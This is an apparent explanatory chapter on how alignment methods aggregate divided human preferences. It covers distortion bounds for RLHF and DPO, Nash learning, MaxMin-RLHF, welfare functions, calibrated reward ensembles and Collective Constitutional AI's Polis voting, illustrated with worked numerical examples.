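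This example used a linear reward on fixed features, and there seems to be no published count of such reversals in a deployed reward model. Ordinary accuracy figures can't provide one, because when only one annotator judges each comparison, nobody can tell which of the model's errors contradict a unanimous preference. Datasets such as MultiPref, where several people judged every pair, would allow a direct test of any reward model whose scores are available. Researchers would still have to separate reversals caused by disagreement elsewhere in the data from ordinary mistakes, for example by refitting the model on only the unanimous pairs and checking whether the errors remain.

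## Nash learning from human feedback: what comparisons hide about strength of preference

The voting rules in the last three sections take into account which response each annotator prefers, but not how strongly. A developer who wants to please people as much as possible on average needs to know both. Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each of the five annotators values each answer about the car ban. Either set of values in this table would produce their rankings.

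| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing majority: each of the three | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Easygoing majority: each of the two | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Easygoing majority: total for all five | 3 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Keen majority: each of the three | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keen majority: each of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Keen majority: total for all five | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the majority is easygoing, the three who prefer A would be almost as happy with B, and B gives the highest total utility. If the majority is keen, the three care strongly about getting A, the other two hardly mind, and A gives far more utility. All fifteen comparisons are the same in both cases, so a rule that picks one response from those comparisons alone must get one of the cases wrong. Choosing A for the easygoing majority loses about a third of the achievable utility, and choosing B for the keen one loses more than three quarters.

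### What hesitation reveals

Comparisons carry more information if annotators sometimes waver. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each annotator an individual Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values two responses at u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]),

where β measures how sharply choices follow differences in utility. At a β of zero, annotators choose by tossing a coin. At a very high β, they almost always pick the response they value more, even if they barely care. As an illustration, the researchers use a β of about 4.6, at which people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time.

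At that β, an annotator who values A at 1 and B at 0.9 picks A in 61% of comparisons. The two cases can now be told apart, because A wins 37% of all comparisons if the majority is easygoing and 75% if it is keen. The pooled votes favour the better response in both cases, even though no annotator stated how strongly they felt.

The votes still understate strong preferences, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap between two responses grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better response, while widening it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than one. Ten people with a gap of 0.1 therefore shift the vote about 2.3 times as much as one person with a gap of 1, even though the total utility gap is the same.

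### How much utility any method can lose

*Distortion* measures the damage. It is the worst-case ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers,

taken over every possible population of annotators. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that a method may deliver only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

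(β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

if there are many candidate responses. The numerator is the effect on the vote of one unit of utility spread thinly over many slight preferences. The denominator is the effect of the same unit as one person's strong preference.

Their proof uses an example in which comparisons can't identify the most valuable response. With a β of 4.6, suppose 2.3% of annotators value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so comparisons between any two responses split evenly. The data would look the same whichever response was the special one, so a developer could only guess. The special response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others about 0.01, so a wrong guess, which is very likely with many responses, reduces average utility by a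 factor of 2.34.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more decisive, because someone who never wavers gives the same answer whether they care a lot or a little. Completely firm rankings, like those of the five annotators, are the extreme case, and there the Borda count's distortion is unbounded.

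If each annotator supplies two or more comparisons, a method that looks for patterns within each person's answers might beat this limit. The limit still applies to RLHF, most respectable voting rules, and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every alternative by majority vote.

### RLHF, DPO and the choice of pairs

Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF produces a model that always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the universal limit and, for large β, at least about β, which is twice that limit. The upper bound is squared because the Borda count compares two responses through their records against other candidates, so votes can understate strong preferences twice. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis because it reaches the same policy.

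RLHF depends on those records, so it also depends on which candidates annotators happen to see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. DPO ranks it above the first response when the third makes up 2% of the sampled candidates, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct that ranking.

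The penalty can make matters much worse, because the policy may be unable to reach the response that the reward model ranks first. Take a β of 10 and three responses:

- M is popular. Almost everyone values it at 1.
- K is tolerable. The same people value it at 0.1.
- L is worth nothing to them, but one annotator in 3,000 values it at 1 and the other two at 0.

K is worth about 300 times as much as L on average, and annotators choose it in 73% of direct comparisons. But suppose M appears in the data 10,000 times as often as K or L, so that nearly every comparison with K or L is against M. L wins 0.038% of those comparisons, because a few annotators favour it, and K wins 0.029%, so the fit gives L a higher reward than K. This is harmless if training can move the policy to M, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model almost never produces M, the penalty confines the policy to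 K and L, and training favours L.

Using constructions like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If a developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited at any β. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may partly reflect which models it compares.

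*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, is much more favorable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model tends to produce. When RLHF limits how extreme a reward can be and there is no mismatch, its distortion is proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can give. Otherwise, distortion also grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, so the enormous gap in the example above between how often M appears in the data and how often the model produces it would matter.

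In the standard procedure, developers sample both responses from the starting model, so the mismatch should be small. It could be large when they reuse comparisons of other models' responses, such as those in the PRISM dataset. The theorems are a better reason to check where the comparisons came from than to abandon RLHF.

### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence by not giving responses individual scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With enough data, this prediction is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often the pair was compared. The model can also represent a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can.

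Training then looks for the best strategy in a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the chance that people prefer their policy's response. In symbols, Nash learning seeks the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

The game treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee that people will prefer its responses more than half the time. But there is always a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time against any other policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

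For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, this policy is a *maximal lottery*. It assigns probabilities to the responses instead of selecting a single winner, and no other set of probabilities beats it on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues linked the policy to maximal lotteries in *Jackpot!*, and Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to work on voting in the 1960s.

We can work out the lottery for the cycle in which two thirds of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of the three responses. An opponent who always answers X beats Y and loses to Z by the same margin, so the lottery avoids losing on average only if z is at least y. Against an opponent who always answers Y, x must be at least z, and against one who always answers Z, y must be at least x. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each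 is one third.

If the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-voter example from earlier sections, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. The lottery gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. (These options have nothing to do with the car ban.)

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a divided population better. They describe three types of people in almost equal numbers, whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in these proportions can switch a reward-maximising policy entirely from one response to another, but it barely changes the equilibrium probabilities.

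But when one response beats all the others, the equilibrium gives the minority no more weight than RLHF does. In the car-ban example, A wins both its contests by three to two. Any policy that sometimes answers B or C would lose on average to one that always answers A, so the maximal lottery gives A every time. A is the last choice of two of the five people, and if one of the three who prefer it changed sides, the lottery would give B every time.

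The result is A whether the majority is easygoing or keen, because the firm rankings are identical. With hesitant annotators and a β of 4.6, the lottery would correctly give B for the easygoing majority and A for the keen one. Nash learning's advantage on average utility therefore depends on annotators hesitating roughly as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

### Self-play and the summarisation experiment

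Developers can't list every response a language model might give, so they approximate the equilibrium by training a policy against an opponent made from its own current or earlier versions. The simplest opponent is the current policy itself. When preferences form a cycle, this can send the policy from X to Z, then to Y and back to X, because each beats the one before. The average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, but the latest version may not, and keeping many copies of a language model takes a lot of storage.

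Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which uses a steadier opponent:

1. Blend the current policy with the starting model. Each response's probability becomes proportional to π(y)¹⁻ᵐ × π₀(y)ᵐ, where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting model and m a small number.
2. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the blend.
3. Use the preference model's predicted chance that the first response wins as its reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the starting model.
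4. Adjust the policy towards responses that win more often, and repeat.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, when the list of responses is finite and training can set each response's probability separately. After T steps, the policy's Kullback–Leibler distance from that equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). With λ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof doesn't cover a large neural network, which can't adjust each response's probability separately.

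The researchers tested the method on summarising text, and Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries. All the trained models beat the starting model in at least 94% of comparisons. The best version of Nash-MD, whose training opponent was mostly the current policy, won 60% of its comparisons with an RLHF model. Plain self-play won 49%, and a model trained only against the starting model won 15%.

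Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. They hadn't tuned the methods carefully, and some of the difference may come from the quality of the preference model and the reward model. The choice of opponent clearly mattered, but the experiment used a single language model as the judge, so it couldn't show how people who disagree would fare.

### What a good average leaves unprotected

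The strongest argument for Nash learning is a proof by Gölz and colleagues that its distortion never exceeds the universal limit, whatever the starting model, the size of the penalty or the way developers choose pairs. They measure distortion against the best policy that is no further from the starting model than the Nash policy.

The proof is short. Write U for the average utility of a policy. Because the logistic curve lies between suitable straight lines, the chance that one policy's response beats another's satisfies

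win rate − ½ ≤ (β/4) × U(first) − (σ(β) − ½) × U(second).

Let the first policy be the Nash policy and the second the one with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The ratio of the second policy's utility to the first's is then at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½), which is the universal limit.

A limit of 2.34 means people receive at least 43% of the best possible average utility, but it doesn't restrict how that utility is divided. If the majority is easygoing, always answering A delivers 64% of the best average, which satisfies the guarantee even though two of the five annotators get nothing. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so the same two people could lose on every prompt.

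Nash learning doesn't reliably avoid bland responses either. Shirali and colleagues describe a summarisation task in which a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have a higher average utility than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first. If these people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the equilibrium of Nash learning without a penalty is also to write a medium summary every time.

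Even the policy with the highest average utility may be unfair. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average isn't enough and leave a measure of fairness to future work. Training for the worst-off group replaces the average with a different objective.

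### What more information buys

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even in unlimited numbers.

Pooled votes can look the same whether people are indifferent or split into two opposed camps, but asking each person twice could separate these cases. An indifferent person's two answers will match about half the time, while those of someone in a firm camp will nearly always match. Repeating the same question would be a poor test, because people may remember their first answer, but related questions can reveal the same pattern. Halpern and colleagues report that, in theory, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population when each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features.

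Shirali and colleagues use a second comparison from the same annotator to correct DPO. Standard DPO treats the share of people who prefer a response as if it came from one person with the average utility gap. Their correction also accounts for how much the gap varies:

share ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Suppose half the population has a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 0. The average gap of 1 predicts a 73% share, while the true figure is 69%, and the correction gives 69% too. But if the gaps are 4 and −2, the true share is 55%, and the correction changes the prediction from 73% to 32%. The approximation works for moderate disagreement and may fail for the severe conflicts where developers most need it.

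Knowing each annotator's type helps further. For cases where every type judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues designed a loss that leads DPO to the policy with the highest average utility, allowing for the usual penalty. The loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that any loss that achieves this must discard the rest. With the five annotators' firm rankings, it could use only the comparison between B and C. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computing and storage.

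Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information. Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals almost the whole mix of preferences under suitable assumptions. Community Alignment already records choices among four responses, so developers may not need a new kind of dataset. The time an annotator takes can also indicate how strongly they feel, and software can record it without extra questions. But a slow answer might only mean that the responses were long or that the annotator was careful.

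### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All these calculations add up different people's utilities, which assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. Many economists have objected that nothing in people's choices can establish this. In the individual Bradley–Terry model, for example, choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap in utility. Suppose the majority is easygoing, but the other two annotators' values are a tenth as large as we assumed and their β is ten times as high. They would make the same choices with the same probabilities, but the totals would now be 3 for A and 2.9 for B, so A would be the better response instead of B.

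More comparisons can't settle which description is right. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same β and utilities between 0 and 1. But if some annotators are more decisive than others, their mild preferences will look like strong ones.

Choices also leave each person's starting point unknown. Adding 0.5 to the value one annotator gives every response would change none of their choices. It wouldn't change which response has the highest average either, but it could change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities gives the same ranking of responses for every set of utilities that fits the choices. They see this as a reason to use the average. Averaging avoids the problem of unknown starting points but not that of unknown scales, since someone still has to choose how much weight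 each person gets.

Some comparisons between people are reasonable despite this objection. In the college-advice example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the students who need a Pell Grant plainly have more at stake than the others. We know this from their circumstances, not from how consistently they choose between chatbot answers. Counting each person's vote equally is also a judgement about how to compare them, because it gives every student the same weight.

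A developer could set each person's favourite response to 1 and least favourite to 0. If the majority cares strongly, this changes A's total from 3.2 to 3 and B's from 0.7 to 2.3. A still wins, but by much less, because each of the two annotators who hardly mind now counts as much as each of the three who care strongly.

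## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

A policy can have a high average score and still fail the same people on every prompt. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. Its objective, called maximin, is to make the lowest group score as high as possible. This objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

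### Why one reward cannot fit two groups

When annotators fall into groups, the pooled votes are a weighted average of the groups' votes. Write η(u) for group u's share of the data and P_u(i, j) for the share of that group who prefer response i to response j. Then

P(i, j) = Σ η(u) P_u(i, j),

with the sum running over the groups. In the car-ban example, the pooled vote for A over B is 60%, which is 40 percentage points from the majority's 100% and 60 from the minority's zero.

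Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features:

distance between the pooled weights and group u's own weights ≥ ε(1 − η(u))/(4D).

D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences. The mismatch is therefore greatest for a distinctive group that supplied little of the data.

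A policy trained on the pooled reward then does worse by that group's standards than a policy trained for the group alone. The researchers call this an impossibility result, and show that the loss is also greater for small and distinctive groups. (The last step of the published proof seems to omit a square, so the exact bound is probably too strong, but the pattern survives.)

If two groups' ideal policies differ, no single policy can be ideal for both, even one trained by maximin. Maximin only changes how the groups share the loss, so the theorem supports a weaker claim than the name "MaxMin-RLHF" suggests.

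### Clustering annotators and training the policy

Developers rarely know the groups in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues infer them with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between sorting people into clusters and refitting a model of each cluster:

1. Start with one reward model for each group the developer expects to find.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest probability.
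3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

In the car ban example, comparing A with either B or C would separate the two groups, but comparing B with C would not, because everyone agrees on that pair. The method therefore needs a record of who made each comparison, and enough comparisons from each person to include some on which the groups disagree.

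Training the policy then repeats a short loop. The developer calculates the policy's average score under each group's reward model, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. When another group's score becomes the lowest, training switches to that group. The objective is to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × (distance from the starting model).

### Experiments with constructed groups

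The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. The researchers simulated a majority that prefers positive reviews and a minority that prefers short ones, with the majority supplying 80% of the data. They used a sentiment classifier to determine the majority's choices, and the minority always chose the shorter text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. Satisfying both groups was easy in this case because a review can be both positive and short.

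The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with more opposed tastes. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, following one instruction per group. In one pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering sorted all of them correctly by its fourth round.

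The researchers also fitted single reward models to the first pair of groups in different proportions. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing.

The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu2-7B's. In the last column, the first group in each pair is the majority.

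| Group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Expert answers | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise answers | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly answers | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The middle column is the proper baseline for MaxMin-RLHF, because the method's reward models came from equal groups. Comparing it with the last column, which it beats by far for the minorities, is unfair. MaxMin-RLHF beats the middle column for all six groups, by about 1 to 8 points, but with only 50 test prompts, chance alone could easily move a win rate by 7 points. The experiment also does not show whether clustering would find a minority of one in eleven, which would have little data for its own reward model.

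Training presumably also improved the answers in ways that GPT-4 rewarded under either instruction, so some of the gains probably have nothing to do with compromise. If pleasing one group always meant displeasing its opposite, the two win rates in each pair would add up to 100%, but those for simple and expert answers add up to 117.5%.

### Maximin in the car-ban example

Maximin needs utilities as well as rankings. Suppose each of our five annotators values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The policy has no reason to use C, because everyone prefers B. If it answers A with probability a and B the rest of the time,

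- each of the three who favour A gets a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.5a
- each of the two who favour B gets 1 − a.

The first amount rises with a and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. That happens at a = 1/3, where the policy answers A one time in three and B two times in three, and each group gets 2/3.

Under maximin, each of the three in the majority gets a third less than if the policy always answered A, but more than the 0.5 they would get if it always answered B. Always answering B gives the highest average utility, 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the maximin mixture.

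These are averages over many answers. A minority member who asks once about the car ban has a one-in-three chance of getting the answer they like least. Chakraborty and colleagues also average each group's score over all prompts, so a group could get answers it dislikes on every political question if it did well enough on the others.

### Group boundaries, small groups and scales

The boundaries between groups determine whom maximin protects. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends stating whether the relevant judgements are those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. If a developer groups people by demographics, raising a group's average may still leave many members dissatisfied, since people in the same group often disagree, as DICES showed. Clustering people by their choices reduces this problem, but someone still has to set the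 number of clusters. Too few clusters merge a small faction into a larger one, while many could let a handful of annotators who misread the instructions form their own cluster and receive the same protection as everyone else.

A group's size doesn't affect the objective. Suppose 999 people rank the responses A, B, C and one person ranks them B, C, A. If she has her own cluster, a maximin policy still answers B two times in three. Compared with always answering A, she gains 0.67 and the others lose 333 in total. A group that dislikes almost everything has even more power. If its favourite response is worth 0.1 to it and all others are worth nothing, the trained model will give only that response, unless this pushes another group below 0.1.

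The scores must also share a scale, which comparisons can't supply, as the previous section explained. If the minority's reward model scored every response 0.5 higher, it would fit their choices equally well, but maximin would answer A two times in three instead of one in three.

A developer could avoid arbitrary starting points for the groups' scores by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. But if that model always answered B, ever answering A would make the two who favour B worse off, so maximin would leave the model unchanged. The developer could instead rescale every group's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this would treat mild and strong preferences alike.

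### Welfare functions between the average and the minimum

A developer who finds both the average and maximin too extreme can choose something in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward for each annotator and combine the rewards with an explicit welfare function, chosen from a family that satisfies six axioms of social choice theory. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, use a family called p-means:

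welfare = [average of (each person's utility)ᵖ]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to people who are badly off. Near p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. For the car ban, these are the best policies:

| Welfare function | Answers A | Answers B | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
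| Average | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Maximin | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Unlike maximin, the geometric mean takes the size of each group into account. With 999 people on one side and one on the other, the policy that maximizes it would answer B only 0.2% of the time. Multiplying one group's scores by ten doesn't change which policy maximizes the geometric mean, but adding a constant to them does.

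Park and colleagues support their method largely with mathematics, including proofs of how much data it needs. Its main practical drawback is that each annotator must supply enough comparisons to estimate a personal reward. The developer also has to defend a particular welfare function, and changing it normally means training again. Shapira and colleagues reduce this second difficulty by breaking the problem into a series of simpler ones that use weighted averages. They also propose preparing a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each welfare function in a chosen range. People could then compare actual policies before committing to a welfare function.

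Explicit welfare functions also give people a reason to exaggerate. Under maximin, the three who favour A could claim that B is worthless to them. The policy would then answer A half the time, and their true utility would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. Park and colleagues address this with a second design. Annotators report how strongly they favour each answer as a set of probabilities, and they face a cost that makes honesty their best strategy. Paid annotators might accept this, but it is hard to imagine charging ordinary users for their feedback.

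### Maximising total welfare with a limit on harm

Another compromise is to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare against a model that chooses between responses at random, and count anyone below that level as harmed. Their problem is to maximise

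Σ w(n) U(n), subject to U(n) ≥ b(n) for every person n,

where U(n) is a person's welfare, w(n) their weight and b(n) their floor. A developer can also set floors for groups. The researchers prove that the solution is the same as maximising a weighted total in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. Everyone else keeps their original weight. Setting the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach gives maximin.

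In the car-ban example, a random choice among the three responses scores 0.5 on average for each annotator. If 0.5 is the floor, always answering B meets it and has the highest average. A floor of 0.6 would require answering A one time in five, and a floor of 2/3 would produce the maximin mixture.

The researchers tested the method on the choices of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. They described the responses by 15 features and estimated how much each person valued each feature. Standard RLHF and maximising total welfare without floors both left some people worse off than random choice would. With floors, nobody fell below the guaranteed level, but average welfare dropped further as the floors rose.

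A few people accounted for most of that loss. Removing any one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off, so the problem of the single dissenter among 1,000 also occurs with real preferences. A guaranteed minimum limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In that example, guaranteeing the dissenter 0.5 would still mean answering B half the time.

In this test, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the estimated preferences and did not train a language model. The figures for individuals are also imprecise. When they split each person's choices in half and estimated people's effects on one another from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. They leave open who should set the floors, which they describe as a question of governance.

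### Ensembles that reproduce the split

These methods need to know which annotator, or at least which group, made each choice. But Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (not the Halpern survey cited earlier), use only the share of votes for each response. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who do. For the car ban, giving 60% of the weight to a model that ranks the responses A, B, C and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A would match all three votes.

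To build an ensemble, the researchers fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining errors, adjust all the weights and repeat. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of two to four models predicted the split on new prompts better than any single model that picks a winner could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. That baseline is easy to beat because it treats a 60% vote as 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%, so the comparison doesn't establish that the ensemble predicts votes better than a well-fitted single reward model.

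Pooled votes can't show who the real groups are, so Halpern and colleagues aim only to reproduce the votes. They prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the ensemble approximately calibrated. This protects against extreme views, but it could also remove the views of the kind of small minority that maximin is meant to protect.

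The developer then trains a policy on each reward model and decides how to use them. The system could show several answers, let the user pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights. For the car ban, a random draw would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%. The three would get 0.8 and the two 0.4, so both the minority's score and the average, 0.64, would be lower than under maximin. This resembles letting a randomly chosen annotator decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule gives nobody a reason to lie, but estimate that it would leave the Community Alignment annotators' total welfare 26% below the best achievable. Training and storing several policies is also expensive, and the data must include several people's judgements of each pair.

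### Personalised answers and the shared default

Giving different people different answers avoids much of the conflict. If the three annotators who favour A receive A and the other two receive B, everyone gets 1, compared with 2/3 under maximin. But it is hard to learn what each person wants from a few comparisons. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's reward depends on the same features. They learn those features from everyone's data, and use each person's data only to learn how that person weights them. When there is too little data to learn each person's weights, they learn one set for each cluster of similar people, which is more reliable but fits each person less closely.

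In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to (groups may overlap). They prove that every group gets the same guarantee on average utility that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group received about 93% of what the best single mixture of coffees would have given it, compared with about 78% under Nash learning. The system must be given a user's groups when it answers, and in the worst case this information doesn't help if the groups are unrelated to preferences.

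Users could also state what they want. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put weights such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt and applied the worst-case idea by training most on the combinations of weights the model handled worst. One model then covered a wide range of trade-offs, and training took 8.95 hours of processor time, less than half as much as any alternative they tested. In their example, those weights come before a question about making a bomb, which illustrates why developers wouldn't want users to control every weight.

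Personalisation may also narrow what people see. A user who always prefers direct answers may stop seeing the arguments on the other side. Halpern and colleagues warn of echo chambers and greater polarisation, and keep their ensembles small for this reason, but they do not measure the risk. A developer could reduce it by occasionally showing an answer from another policy.

Even a personalised system needs a shared default for users it knows nothing about. Brodkey and colleagues can provide one by adding a group that contains everyone. But personalisation can't satisfy people who also care what the chatbot tells others (see the section on Arrow's theorem). The two annotators who think the chatbot shouldn't take sides on the car ban may be among them.

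## Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's public input: pooling views on rules

A developer could choose the shared default by asking the public what rules a chatbot should follow. People would vote on general statements, such as "the AI should present both sides", and the developer would apply the winning rules to prompts nobody had voted on. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI. In 2025, OpenAI instead asked people to rank particular responses, then tried to infer what rules they wanted.

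### Voting on statements

Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a constitution, a list of principles compiled by its own staff. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults produced another. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track.

The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many people submitted off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably overrepresents people who follow AI.

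Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't match its totals.)

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements and kept 275. Moderation removed three quarters of the statements, far more than the voting did. The rejected statements were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, or impossible for a constitution to put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Much of what was removed was surely repetition, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the work, concedes that some decisions were subjective and that reasonable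 people could disagree with them.

### How Polis rewards agreement across groups

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a Polis measure called *group-aware consensus*. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants. The score of a statement s is

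GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

where the product runs over the groups, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Three invented statements illustrate the effect:

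| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Kept |
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | Dropped |
| 75% | 100% | 84% | 0.75 | Kept |

The statement in the second row has more supporters than the one in the third, but it ranks below it because it divides the smaller group. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives the same order as taking their geometric mean, which the previous section placed between the average and maximin. Here, though, each group counts equally, whatever its size.

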